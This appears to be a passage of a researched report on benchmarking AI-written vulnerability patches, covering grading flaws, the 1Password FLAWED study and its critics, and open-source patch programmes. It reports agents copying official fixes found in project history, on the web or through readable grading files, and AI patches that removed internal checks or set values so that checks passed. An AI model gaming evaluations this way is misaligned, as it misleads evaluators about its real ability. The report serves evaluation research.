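- **The bugs:** which tests decide success, what form the PoC takes, whether the project's history comes with the code, and which languages the benchmark covers.

Some of these can give away the answer. In three cases, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 found an existing fix and followed it.

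While fixing a flaw in xz, a Go library for compressed files, the agent had web search on and fetched the official fix with its fourth action. In its final message, it cited the page and said its patch took the same approach.

In bluemonday, which removes dangerous code from web content, the agent had the project's full history. The bug report mentioned an earlier, related bug. The agent searched the history for that bug's number, found a fix containing the change it needed, and copied that change almost line for line.

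In the test on a PHP flaw, the researchers had given the agent administrator rights to avoid build problems. Those rights also let it read the folder with the grading files, where a configuration file gave the location of the official fix. The agent's edits matched that fix exactly.

Maintainer tests don't detect copying, because a faithful copy of the official fix passes them, as the xz and bluemonday patches did. Le and colleagues point out that searching the history was reasonable and that a human developer would have done the same. But a new vulnerability has no official fix yet, so a benchmark that lets an agent find the fix overstates how well the agent would do on new vulnerabilities.

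An agent that can run commands can download the project's history directly, even with the web-search tool switched off. The researchers' normal setup therefore blocks internet access, deletes the history, withholds administrator rights and keeps the grading files where the agent can't read them. Endor Labs' *Recall, not reasoning* reports similar leaks in another security benchmark, along with signs of memorised fixes and errors in scoring.

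### Correct work marked as failure

A faulty setup can also make an agent look worse than it is. Claude Code uses a smaller model to check whether each command is safe to run. The researchers' network had no route to that model, so every command waited about two minutes before it ran. At that rate, 15 commands would have used up their usual limit of 30 minutes per bug. The agent's log didn't record the delay, so a tester could easily have blamed the main model for being slow. The delay affected large projects most, because they need more commands.

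In Fiber, a Go framework for building websites, the agent fixed the flaw correctly and then updated a test to cover it. The maintainers had changed the same test file. The grading script stopped when it could not apply their changes to the agent's version of the file, and the benchmark recorded a failed patch. Such clashes affected up to about 32% of the bugs in one full run, and they penalise agents that write tests. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' test.

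### Thirteen benchmarks and datasets

Le and colleagues then checked 13 existing benchmarks and datasets for the same problems. Five are used with AI agents, five come from older research on automatic repair, and three are collections of vulnerabilities with no way to run the code.

None of the five benchmarks used with agents addresses all nine problems. Among the security benchmarks, SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix test a patch only against the PoC. Six of the 13 benchmarks, including SEC-bench and ARVO, leave the full project history in place, so an agent might find the official fix there. None of the 13 blocks internet access at the network level.

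These are weaknesses in design, and the survey doesn't measure how often agents exploited them. It also leaves out some newer work. Le and colleagues found that every security benchmark with runnable code in their survey covers a single language family, but *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *PatchEval-Verified*, had already covered three languages.

Based on the findings, Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, suggests that buyers of AI patching tools ask whether the vendor's score included maintainer tests, whether the agent had access to the internet or the project's history, what information the prompt included about building the code, and how the vendor counted timeouts and setup errors.

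### A larger study of the same idea

Yu and colleagues had already used maintainer tests on a larger scale in March 2026. Shi and Xing worked on both papers, so the studies aren't independent. The March study covers 209 vulnerabilities in 20 C and C++ projects. The researchers ran three AI repair systems with each of two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and gave each combination five attempts per vulnerability.

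Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the existing tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the maintainers' tests. The share ranged from 32% to 50% depending on the system and model. Yu and colleagues compared the failed patches with the official fixes and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the program's specification | 680 (54%) | range() rejects mixed limits |
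| Changes the wrong function | 515 (41%) | a patch to Python guards the place where a missing value causes a crash, not the place where the program should have required it |
| Poor code | 55 (4%) | a check for overflow that may disappear when the program is built |

The overflow check was in LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers. The AI system's patch added two numbers and then checked whether the result was too large. C++ lets a compiler assume that this kind of addition never overflows, so the compiler may remove the check. The maintainers' patch instead used a function designed to detect overflow safely.

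The failures clustered on certain vulnerabilities. For 59 of the 209, every patch that passed the ordinary tests failed the maintainers' test, while for another 65, every such patch passed it. Trying again with a different system may therefore produce another wrong patch.

Yu and colleagues also read the 1,702 patches that passed the maintainers' tests. They judged 74% equivalent to the official fix and about 16% correct but slower or harder to follow. The other 172 (10%) were wrong. Some made a buffer far larger without correcting the miscalculation that overflowed it. Others removed one of the program's internal checks, or changed a value just beforehand so that the check would pass.

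*Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark of Python vulnerabilities, found a much smaller problem. Of 119 AI patches that stopped the exploit, 104 also passed the project's functional tests, and reviewers judged 98 of those equivalent to the developers' fix. The other 6% were wrong. One possible reason is that many Python flaws don't cause a crash, so an exploit test has to check the program's behaviour more closely. The two studies also define failure differently. In *Vul4Py*, reviewers decided which patches were wrong, while the 42% in the larger study is the share that failed a test, which can include valid patches.

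### Valid fixes that fail the test

The way developers write these tests makes such mistakes likely. According to Yu and colleagues, developers in many projects run the fixed program on the PoC and save its output as the expected result. For the XML library libxml2, that output includes an error message, so a patch could safely reject the same bad file and still fail because it words the message differently. A Python test may require a particular type of error. This is more reasonable, since other programs may depend on the type, but an AI agent can't be sure which type the maintainers chose.

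The tests in CVE-Bench, Gatti Pinheiro's benchmark of 20 Python vulnerabilities, had the same weakness as maintainers' tests, although an AI model wrote them. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (Gatti Pinheiro, 2026) reports a correction made on 28 May 2026 because five of the tests had rejected valid fixes that differed from the official one. The model had written the tests from the official fixes, so it had seen only one correct answer for each vulnerability.

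A quarter of the tests were therefore wrong, but correcting them raised the scores by only 3 to 7 percentage points. Each AI model attempted every vulnerability three times, with different instructions, so 15 of its 60 attempts were judged by a faulty test. The correction changed the result of about two to four of those 15 attempts.

The ranking didn't change either, and the best model, GPT-5.5, still succeeded in only half of its attempts. But the small changes from the correction made some differences between OpenAI's models and those of another company, Poolside, statistically significant.

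The original PATCHEVAL tests had a similar fault. When Wei and colleagues released the benchmark in 2025, the best system fixed 23% of the flaws. The best score on *PatchEval-Verified*, which has the rewritten tests, is 84%. Newer models probably explain much of the rise, but finding out how much would require grading the same patches with both sets of tests. *ExploreRepair* (2026) had to drop seven of 176 PATCHEVAL flaws because the original test code wouldn't compile with the vulnerable project.

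These errors in both directions give a rough range for the share of bugs Opus 4.7 correctly fixed in the Northwestern study. Suppose 10% of its 68 passing patches were wrong, as in the review by Yu and colleagues. If all 33 patches that stopped the PoC but failed the maintainers' test were also wrong, the model correctly fixed about 61 of the 112 bugs, or 55%. If all 33 were valid alternatives, it fixed about 94, or 84%. The true share is probably closer to 55%, because Yu and colleagues found a fault in each of the rejected patches they read, and the CVE-Bench correction reversed few results. Le and colleagues could narrow the range by reading the 33 patches, which would probably take a few days.

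### Fixes that came without a test

Maintainer tests can't be used to judge patches for a bug whose original fix came without a test, and Le and colleagues left those bugs out. There may be many of them, as Gatti Pinheiro found when building CVE-Bench.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset probably favours well-maintained projects. It's hard to tell which way this shifts the scores. An agent may find tidy, well-tested code easier to patch. But maintainers may be more likely to write a test when a bug is subtle, which would make the bugs in the dataset harder than average.

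A new vulnerability has no maintainer test either, so a project can't use this method to decide whether to accept an AI patch unless someone writes the test first. For range(), that would take a line or two of code, once the maintainers had decided what the function should return for mixed limits. The agent could then see the test while it worked, but it might fit its patch to that one example, so the maintainers would be wise to also test a few mixed pairs that they keep hidden from the agent.

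## The 1Password study and the dispute over its grading

Le and colleagues judged AI patches by running tests, whereas Mierczuk and colleagues, whose Copy Fail results came up earlier, used AI models both to write the patches and to grade them. They published their study, FLAWED, on 6 August 2026 as the first project of Off-by-1 Labs, a research unit at the password manager company 1Password. The name stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects", meaning changes that look like fixes but aren't.

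The researchers reported that only 26% of the patches were clean fixes. News sites repeated the figure, and critics soon objected to the grading and to the instructions the agents had received. 1Password revised the study on 26 October 2026.

### Six flaws and 6,480 patches

In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviewed Hoodlet, one of the researchers, about how his team chose its targets. The team wanted flaws serious enough that a company in a hurry might ask an AI model for a fix. The flaws also had to be recent enough that the official fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and each official fix had to change several files, functions or code paths.

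| Software | What an attacker could do | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel (Copy Fail) | gain administrator rights from an ordinary account | 7.8 |
| Google Chrome | break out of the barrier that separates web pages from the computer | 8.3 |
| Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs | run code on the server, given an account | 8.8 |
| Exim, a mail server | run code without an account | 9.8 |
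| Spring AI, a Java framework for AI applications | run code without an account | 9.8 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | run code by planting instructions in text that the agent reads | 10.0 |

The two agents were OpenAI's Codex with ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. Each worked in three environments. In the first it wrote a patch in a single attempt, in the second it could revise the patch after a test script checked it, and in the third it explored the project freely.

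The researchers also wrote nine prompts for each flaw, varying the writing style, the instructions and the accuracy of the information. Each model made 20 attempts at each combination, or 540 per flaw (3 × 9 × 20), for a total of 6,480 attempts (540 × 6 × 2).

An AI model then read the record of each attempt to check whether the agent had looked for the official fix. The researchers left out 400 attempts for this reason and reported results for the other 6,080.

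### Five possible outcomes

The graders put each patch into one of five classes. 1Password numbers them, but descriptions are easier to follow:

| Outcome | Original flaw | Other effects | Share of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fix | closed | none | 26.0% |
| Fix with changed behaviour | closed | wrong changes to what the program does | 20.1% |
| No fix | open | no new vulnerability | 49.3% |
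| Fix with a new flaw | closed | a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| No fix and a new flaw | open | a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

The last three rows together make up the 53.9% that 1Password counts as failures. Their shares come from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, which covered the August version. SANS, a security training organisation, gives 2.1% for the last row.

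Most patches in the second row are regressions, such as those that rejected valid inputs. But 1Password also includes in that row patches that replaced an allowlist with a blocklist, which weakens security because the program now accepts anything its developers didn't think to forbid.

The October revision left the main results alone and changed some of what surrounds them:

| | August version | October version |
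|---|---|---|
| Clean fixes | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Fixes with changed behaviour | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Unfixed, newly vulnerable or both | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Success with accurate guidance | 65.0% | 31% |
| Success with wrong guidance | 15.2% | 15% |
| What the researchers had expected | more than 30% of patches would fail | more than 67% would succeed |

The August figures for guidance come from flyingpenguin, the blog of Davi Ottenheimer, one of the study's harshest critics. The two figures for wrong guidance agree, so the 65.0% and the 31% probably measure different things. One of these percentages may include fixes that changed the program's behaviour, or cover fewer prompts. 1Password's own figure of 31% for "carefully-vetted, known-correct" guidance is safer to use.

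The two accounts in the last row are hard to reconcile. In August the researchers had expected a high failure rate and found a higher one, but in the October account they had expected a high success rate and didn't find it. Both can be true only if they expected roughly 30% to 33% of patches to fail. This doesn't affect the data, but it is a reason not to treat the result as confirming or refuting a prediction.

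1Password's publicity was less precise than the study. In August, the company reported failure rates for "AI-generated patches" on its *Off-by-1 Labs* page without mentioning that the researchers had chosen six flaws with complex fixes. Wheeler notes that news summaries often left out the word "complex" too.

The same page says 17% of AI-generated patches were robust fixes. In eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Hoodlet describes the figure as 17% of the clean fixes, which would be only about 4% of all patches. The lab's page is almost certainly right, because the researchers judged more than a third of the clean fixes "fragile". Clean fixes made up 26% of all patches, and removing a third of them leaves about 17%.

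### Spring AI: escaping characters

A fragile patch blocks the known way of reaching a dangerous feature but leaves the feature in place. 1Password's main example, Spring AI, was already in the August version, as SecurityBrief UK shows.

While running, a program built with Spring can evaluate expressions, which are short pieces of text such as "price > 10". Spring's full evaluator can also call other Java code, so an attacker who controls the text can make the server run commands. According to 1Password, the correct fix was to use a restricted evaluator, which blocks such calls.

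Both models often kept the unsafe evaluator and escaped certain characters in the user's text, which means marking them so that the program treats them as ordinary text instead of as part of a command. This can stop the text in the PoC, but it is secure only if the programmer has thought of every character that matters and every path by which text reaches the evaluator. A developer who later adds another path must also remember to escape the text there.

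Log4j's maintainers made the same choice in version 2.15.0, when they limited JNDI lookups instead of turning them off. Like that release, the Spring AI patches left the program better protected than before, so they aren't weakenings in the strict sense. They are closer to blocklist fixes, and they can cause regressions because a legitimate expression may contain one of the escaped characters.

Replaying the proof-of-concept exploit can't distinguish a patch that escapes the input text from a proper fix. A tester could tell them apart by submitting a harmless expression that only the evaluator's full version accepts. If the expression is still evaluated, the dangerous feature is still there, whatever the patch does to the text beforehand.

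### Chromium: the flaw moved to a callback

The Chrome flaw was a use-after-free in the part of the macOS version that lets web pages work with files on the user's computer. In a use-after-free, the program keeps using memory after freeing it. Something else may occupy that memory by then, and an attacker who controls what it holds may be able to take over the program.

Many agents chose the same general design as the official fix. But in 38.5% to 41.9% of those patches, according to flyingpenguin's account of the August paper, the agent moved the flaw into a callback, which runs later. The general pattern of this mistake is:

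1. The program starts a job that involves some object and sets up a callback to finish it.
2. Before the callback runs, something else happens, such as the user closing the page, and the program frees the object.
3. The callback runs and uses the object's old memory.

A safe callback either checks that the object still exists or keeps it alive until the job is done.

These patches are weakenings because each one fixes the original vulnerability but introduces another of the same kind at a different moment. The old PoC may well stop working, because it depends on the original timing. A tester would have to run the program with a sanitizer and interrupt the job at each point where the program is waiting to see whether the callback handles the interruption correctly.

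The patches also show why the five classes are hard to apply. One careful reviewer might call such a patch "no fix" because the same kind of memory error remains, while another might call it a fix with a new flaw. Either way, it belongs in the 53.9%. The AI graders scored many of these patches as clean fixes, so the 26.0% includes some patches that left Chrome vulnerable.

### How well the models graded

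Both models graded each patch. The one that had written the patch graded it in a new conversation with a different prompt. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the two grades because the models differed systematically in how they graded their own work. If one model graded a patch as clean and the other graded it as no fix, the patch added half a point to each class.

The researchers then reviewed some patches themselves. Trail of Bits, the security company that built Buttercup, collected the agreement rates from the August paper in a September critique, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*:

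| Who agreed | On what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A model grading its own patch and a human reviewer | which of the five outcomes applies | 65.9% |
| A model grading its own patch and a human reviewer | whether the original flaw is closed | 87.7% |
| A model grading its own patch and a human reviewer | whether the patch adds a new flaw | 70.5% |
| The two models | which of the five outcomes applies | 63.2% |

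When two graders give the same patch different outcomes, at least one must be wrong. The models differed on 36.8% of patches, so their error rates add up to at least 36.8%, an average of at least 18.4% each. This minimum holds whether or not the human reviewers were right.

The 65.9% agreement rate could make the graders look worse than they were. The researchers picked out cases for human review where the two models disagreed, and those are likely to be the hardest patches. If such cases made up most of the reviewed sample, agreement across all 6,080 patches would be higher.

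Averaging can't correct an error that both models make. A model that overlooks a mistake while writing a patch may well overlook it while grading, and two models with similar training may overlook the same mistakes. This seems to have happened with Copy Fail, where the graders caught only 24 of the 248 patches that repeated the kernel's off-by-one error, though they also had a faulty reference.

Counting the Copy Fail errors that the graders missed would raise the reported rate of new vulnerabilities from 4.5% to about 8%. This is only an illustration, because it corrects only one grading mistake in one program. Some of the patches with Copy Fail errors may already be counted in the 4.5% because a grader noticed a different flaw in them. The Chromium patches could push the rate higher, but the graders may also have reported new flaws that didn't exist.

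The agreement rates suggest that neither 4.5% nor 8% deserves much confidence. The models' judgments about new flaws differed from the human reviewers' in 29.5% of the reviewed cases, more than six times the 4.5% rate.

### Wrong instructions and no testing

Trail of Bits also examined the code and data that 1Password had released, and argued that the 26% combines very different experiments. Two of the nine prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix, and they account for 22% of the data. Another 36% or so comes from the environment in which agents couldn't build or run code. (The two groups overlap.)

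Both conditions are worth testing. Bug reports sometimes name the wrong cause, like the Vvveb report that attributed the bug to a single special character. But how much these trials lower the average depends on how many the researchers chose to run, so readers need to see their results separately.

1Password's figures allow a rough correction for the prompts that gave bad advice. If those prompts make up 22% of the data and produced clean fixes 15% of the time, the other 78% must have done so about 29% of the time to give an average of 26% ((26 − 0.22 × 15) ÷ 0.78). Bad advice therefore explains only about three percentage points of the low score. The 29% estimate is consistent with the 31% that 1Password reports for vetted guidance.

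The ban on testing could matter more, but its effect has a limit. Even if none of the untested patches were clean, about 41% of the rest would be (26 ÷ 0.64). The true figure is presumably lower, because some agents surely wrote a clean patch without running it.

Several other objections are harder to put a number on:

- ChatGPT 5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort and Opus 4.8 at high, which were the default settings. Neither ran at its maximum, and the researchers didn't measure what more effort would have done.
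- Agents that had the PoC were told to stop once their patch defeated it, but the graders also looked at paths the PoC didn't use.
- Agents had to leave existing tests alone, although a correct fix sometimes changes what a test should expect.

The rule about stopping seems the most serious of these. An agent that obeyed it would lose marks for skipping work it had been told not to do. PatchBench had a milder form of this problem because it asked agents to fix the root cause, but they could check their work only against the PoC.

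The graders also made errors that counted against the agents. Trail of Bits found that 8% of the verdicts on ActiveMQ treated an intended change in behaviour as a regression. ActiveMQ was one of six programs, so correcting these verdicts would add at most about 1.3 percentage points to the overall rate of clean fixes.

The choice of flaws matters more than any of this. Clean-fix rates ranged from 3% on one flaw to 60% on another, and Trail of Bits calculates a standard error of about nine percentage points for the average. With only six flaws, that gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 49%. Making 1,080 attempts on each flaw doesn't narrow the interval, because another attempt on Exim doesn't show how often fixes would succeed in a seventh program. The interval would also apply only to flaws with complex fixes, since the researchers excluded simple ones.

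### What the 86% measures

Trail of Bits reported a more favourable result. Its engineers counted only the trials in which agents could run code, had not been told to apply the wrong fix, and had not consulted the official fix. In those trials, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit 1Password had supplied.

This result comes from recorded tests, so the AI graders' mistakes don't affect it. But the tests replay a proof-of-concept exploit, and Trail of Bits says that blocking the exploit doesn't establish a complete repair. In Spring AI, escaping one character could be enough for a patch to count as a fix.

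The AI graders rated about 1,581 of all 6,080 patches clean (26.0%). Trail of Bits kept 3,067 patches, of which 2,634 (86%) blocked the exploit. Even if all of the clean patches were among the 3,067, the clean rate in that group would be about 52%. At least 1,053 of the 2,634 patches that blocked the exploit (40%) therefore weren't clean by the graders' standards.

That is close to PatchBench, where about 39% of the Codex patches that stopped the PoC failed another check. The agreement is partly luck, because the 1Password study's 40% is a minimum and its grades are unreliable. But PatchBench used fuzzing and output comparison instead of a model's grades, so its result is some independent evidence that patches often block an exploit without repairing the flaw.

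### Compared with what?

The study had no human baseline, so readers can't tell whether programmers given the same six flaws, the same time and the same misleading notes would have done better than 26%.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows why a human baseline is useful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes, along with 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes. A model with a 34% approval rate would therefore have half the human rate, even though about two thirds of its changes were rejected.

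To produce a baseline, 1Password would have needed programmers to write new fixes without seeing the official ones. Grading the official fixes wouldn't have worked, because the graders treated those fixes as the right answer.

Trail of Bits supplied a rate of incomplete fixes by humans from its consulting work, in which its engineers find vulnerabilities in clients' software and later check whether the clients' fixes work. In 236 assessments between 2024 and 2026, the first fixes for 283 of 2,265 vulnerabilities (12.5%) didn't fully resolve the problem. That is higher than Li and Paxson's estimate of 7%, probably because Trail of Bits checked every fix.

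The 12.5% is useful but not directly comparable to 1Password's 53.9%. The clients knew their own code, had detailed and accurate reports, and were fixing whatever the engineers had found, easy or hard. Trail of Bits acknowledges that a direct comparison would need the same tasks and working conditions. The 12.5% may also be too low, because clients sometimes corrected a bad fix after an informal conversation, before the formal review.

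### The critics and 1Password's response

Trail of Bits has an interest in the outcome. Its engineers and AI agents fix flaws in open-source software through its Patch the Planet programme, which Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) credits to a partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI makes one of the two models in the study, and the 1Password paper criticises patches from the programme. 1Password also had an interest, because it was using the paper to launch a new research unit. Trail of Bits' main counts come from data that 1Password has published, so readers can check them.

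Hussain (2026) reports in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that all three of the 1Password paper's authors worked at Trail of Bits immediately before joining 1Password. Hussain also used to work at Trail of Bits.

Hussain's complaint is mainly about scholarship. The paper cites 19 sources, mostly company blog posts, and claims there is very little earlier work in the area. It doesn't mention Meta's AutoPatchBench, which had already found a large gap between stopping a PoC and fixing a flaw. Hussain also found arithmetic errors, including a 2.8 rounded to "roughly 4", and a diagram that lacks the markings its caption describes. The paper's "peer review" was a reading by three people in the industry.

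This suggests that the researchers checked their work less carefully than the paper's academic form implies, though it doesn't show that the 26% is wrong. The missing references also matter in practice, because AutoPatchBench and similar projects had already tried grading patches by running them.

1Password has kept its main figures and answered part of the criticism. In the October version, it describes the 26% as an average over prompts of mixed accuracy and gives the results for vetted and wrong guidance near the top. It says the first phase was meant to imitate limits developers might plausibly face, such as default settings, a tight budget and mistaken bug reports. It accepts that the limits it chose may have held the agents back, and proposes studying stronger verification next. The company notes that Hoodlet helped write the August paper but not the October changes.

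The updated post omits the 65.9% agreement rate and the fact that the tested models did the grading, which is the more damaging criticism.

The post includes advice from Anthropic, whose model was also in the study. Anthropic thinks AI models can now write patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommends checking patches by running them instead of having a model read them, with human experts making the final decision. Running the code would probably have caught some of the Chromium patches, but only with a test that made the callback run late.

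An attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, so at a success rate of 26% a clean fix cost about $9.50. But someone still has to find the one clean patch among roughly four. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, Mierczuk and colleagues argue that an engineer who understands a flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written the fix. That is plausible for complex flaws like these six, but less convincing for a missing length check, where the right fix is easy to recognise.

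### What survives the dispute

The 26% figure isn't a usable estimate of how often AI agents fix vulnerabilities, because it comes from six hard flaws, an arbitrary mix of good and bad working conditions, and graders that often accepted bad fixes and rejected good ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since the study.

The results better support a weaker claim, that agents working under these conditions often left the original flaw open. The graders marked 48.4% of patches as closing it, including those that changed behaviour or added a new vulnerability. On that question they disagreed with human reviewers in 12.3% of the cases reviewed. If those cases were typical and every disagreement went the same way, the true share would be between about 36% and 61%. Even at the top of that range, about 39% of patches left the original flaw open.

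The grading dispute probably doesn't undermine the effect of wrong guidance either. The same graders scored both groups on the same six flaws, so a general tendency to be too strict or too lenient would affect both rates. To halve only one of them, the bias would have to treat the two groups differently. It is therefore worth a maintainer's time to check the diagnosis in a bug report before handing it to an agent.

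Anyone can check the strongest findings without relying on a model's grade, because the escaped characters, the callbacks and the repeated kernel error are visible in the published patches. Another finding of this kind is that the models tended to repair the path used in the PoC and miss a parallel path to the same flaw, as Chromium's developers did in 2021. Flyingpenguin accepts this finding despite its hostility to the study.

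Other researchers could settle much of the argument by regrading the published patches, including the 400 that 1Password left out of its results. They would need a corrected reference for Copy Fail and, for each of the six programs, tests that try other paths to the flaw and compare normal behaviour. They could then report the trials with wrong advice and the trials without testing separately. Shen and colleagues built checks of this kind for 213 tasks, so six should be manageable, although Chrome and the Linux kernel are much harder to test than most of the programs in PatchBench.

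## AI-written patches sent to open-source projects

1Password's researchers tested their AI-written patches without sending them to the projects concerned, but other AI-written patches do reach maintainers. In June 2026 OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, a programme in which security engineers use OpenAI's models to find flaws in open-source software and help fix them. Google and Anthropic run their own programmes. The quality of the accepted fixes depends on what the sender checks beforehand and how much time the maintainer has to check the rest.

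### From finding to pull request

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the work in roughly this order:

1. The engineers ask the maintainers what kind of help they want.
2. They search for flaws with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work.
3. An engineer reproduces each finding, compares it with the project's documentation and threat model (a statement of which attackers the project defends against), removes duplicates and corrects the severity rating.
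4. The engineers write a patch and tests in the form the maintainers prefer, and submit them. On GitHub this is a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers can review and then merge into the code.
5. The maintainers decide which patches to use and how to disclose the flaw.

Trail of Bits engineers reviewed every security finding before a maintainer saw it. That review establishes whether the flaw is real, but not whether the patch fixes all of it. OpenAI gives much less detail about how the engineers test patches and, unlike PatchBench, doesn't list checks that every patch must pass.

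Some of the programme's methods for finding flaws could also test fixes. One tool identifies the pattern behind an old CVE and searches other projects for it. AI judges filter out false positives and duplicates before an engineer looks at the results. A search based on a newly fixed flaw might find a variant that the patch missed.

Another method is differential testing, in which engineers give the same inputs to several programs that follow the same standard and investigate any difference in their outputs. According to Trail of Bits, this exposed several problems in cryptographic libraries. PatchBench leaves open how to check a patch for a new vulnerability, which has no reference patch. A second program that follows the same standard could serve as the reference instead, although both programs might make the same mistake, and most software has no such counterpart.

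The server software NATS shows why a search for variants is useful. Trail of Bits (2026) lists three reports about it that, judging by their titles, describe the same kind of mistake with three different settings. After an administrator changed the setting, the server kept applying the old value to some users who were already connected. By 22 June the maintainers had merged patches for two of the reports, and the third patch was still open. Anyone reviewing the first patch had good reason to check whether other settings had the same problem.

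Trail of Bits has since released two add-ons for coding agents, which it announced under the headline "Your AI agent fixed the bug, but what else did it change?" One add-on is for writing patches and the other is for finding regressions.

### What the totals leave out

The first week produced 64 pull requests and 51 public issues (bug reports) across 19 projects. A later, undated tally in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* covers 72 codebases.

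| | First week, to 22 June 2026 | Later total |
|---|---|---|
| Patches written | 64 | 679 |
| Merged | 37 (58%) | 472 (70%) |
| Still open | 27 (42%) | 207 (30%) |

The rise from 58% to 70% probably happened only because maintainers had more time. A patch sent on a Thursday may well still be open the following Monday.

Project maintainers, not Trail of Bits, wrote nine of the 37 merged patches in the first-week list. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, wrote eight after Trail of Bits privately reported the flaws, and the maintainers of go-jose, a library for signed and encrypted data, wrote the ninth. Excluding those nine, Trail of Bits had sent 55 patches and the maintainers had merged 28 of them, or 51%.

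Many of the patches weren't security fixes. Ten of the 37 went to RustCrypto, a set of cryptographic libraries, where Trail of Bits mostly corrected arithmetic and also added a feature. Others added automatic scanning at python.org or made a confirmation message clearer. Trail of Bits says its best contributions may not have been bug fixes. These changes are useful, but including them means the merge rate doesn't measure how often AI-written security patches succeed.

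Neither tally has a category for patches that maintainers refused. The first-week list divides pull requests into merged and open, and merged and open patches account for all 679 in the later total. Either no maintainer had turned down a patch, or Trail of Bits left the rejected ones out. The tallies also don't show how often maintainers changed patches before merging them. One maintainer said the patches "only needed minor tweaks on our side", which is encouraging, but Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish.

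A test result applies only to the version tested. If a maintainer makes even a small change to a patch, such as moving a check or simplifying a condition, the engineer's earlier fuzzing doesn't cover the new version. The figures would be more informative if Trail of Bits published the submitted and merged versions of each patch, the reason for every refusal, and any later commit that corrected the fix.

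### freenginx: the maintainers wrote their own fix

freenginx is a web server that developers split off from the better-known nginx. In the first week, Trail of Bits filed eight reports about it. By 22 June the maintainers had fixed five, but hadn't merged any pull request from Trail of Bits. Its patches for the other three were still open.

The project's changelog for version 1.31.3, reproduced in FreeBSD's *www/freenginx-devel*, makes it possible to guess what happened to most of the reports.

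| Part of freenginx | Trail of Bits' patch on 22 June | Likely entry in the 1.31.3 changelog |
|---|---|---|
| Mail proxy (two reports) | none listed | bug fixed, with thanks to Trail of Bits |
| Compression | none listed | bug fixed, with thanks to Trail of Bits |
| Requests using gRPC | none listed | crash fixed, with thanks to Trail of Bits |
| HTTP/3 | none listed | bug fixed, nobody thanked |
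| Perl callbacks | open | bug fixed, with thanks to Trail of Bits and 1Password |
| Variable substitution | open | new checks against buffer overruns, nobody thanked |
| Sending files over HTTP/2 | open | none |

Trail of Bits may have written patches for the five fixed reports too. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence. The eight reports are numbers 21 to 28 and the open patches are 31, 35 and 36, so five numbers between 28 and 36 are unaccounted for. They could be patches for the five fixed reports that the maintainers closed in favour of their own fixes, but they could also be unrelated reports from other people.

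flyingpenguin, summarising 1Password's August paper, says that the freenginx maintainers shipped their own fix in place of a Trail of Bits patch, and that a client could crash the server because of a mistake in it. The post doesn't identify the flaw. The Perl entry is the likeliest candidate, because it is the only one in which the maintainers thank both Trail of Bits and two of the 1Password researchers.

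The Perl module lets administrators run Perl code inside the web server. Perl keeps reference counts for its objects, much as the Linux kernel does. Judging by the title of Trail of Bits' report, freenginx kept Perl objects for a callback to use later without increasing their reference counts. Perl could then free an object before the callback ran.

Trail of Bits' patch was titled "Fix Perl async callback refcounts", so it presumably raised the count when freenginx stored the callback and lowered it afterwards. This is hard to get right because a request can finish normally, fail or end early when the client disconnects, and the program must lower the count exactly once in each case.

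The changelog records that the maintainers fixed a bug in the module, but not how their fix worked or what it missed. 1Password's researchers may have reported the crash before the release, in which case version 1.31.3 contains the corrected fix. They may also have found the original flaw independently.

Trail of Bits' version wasn't necessarily better. Mierczuk and colleagues use two patches from the Patch the Planet programme as a case study in the limits of AI-written fixes. If they and flyingpenguin are both right, the programme produced flawed patches and also prompted a maintainer to write one.

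flyingpenguin combines freenginx with Copy Fail and concludes that human programmers scored "zero for two" in the paper. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, particularly when both are known because something went wrong. A fairer comparison would put both freenginx fixes through the same tests. For a fault like this one, a tester could build each version with a sanitizer and let requests finish, fail and end early while a callback was waiting. The tester would also confirm that ordinary Perl code still gave the right results.

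Maintainers often have good reasons to write their own fix, because they know the code and will have to maintain it. In one case, the freenginx maintainers also seem to have gone beyond the reported flaw. Their new checks on variable substitution are meant to stop buffer overruns even when other code contains an error. But a maintainer's replacement needs as much testing as the original patch, and it may get less if everyone assumes the outside engineers have already done the testing.

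### How Google and Anthropic handle patches

In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI agent that writes security patches. The agent uses fuzzing and program analysis to investigate a flaw and test its changes, and another model compares the old code with the new to look for regressions. At the time, Google DeepMind's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, and they had sent 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months. The compulsory human check that OpenAI describes is on the finding rather than the patch.

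Google's Chrome team uses a similar process on its own code, according to AppSec Santa (2026), which cites a Google post of 30 July. One agent writes several candidate patches, a second chooses among them, and others write tests. A Chrome developer then reviews the result. Team Atlanta had good results from a similar selection step.

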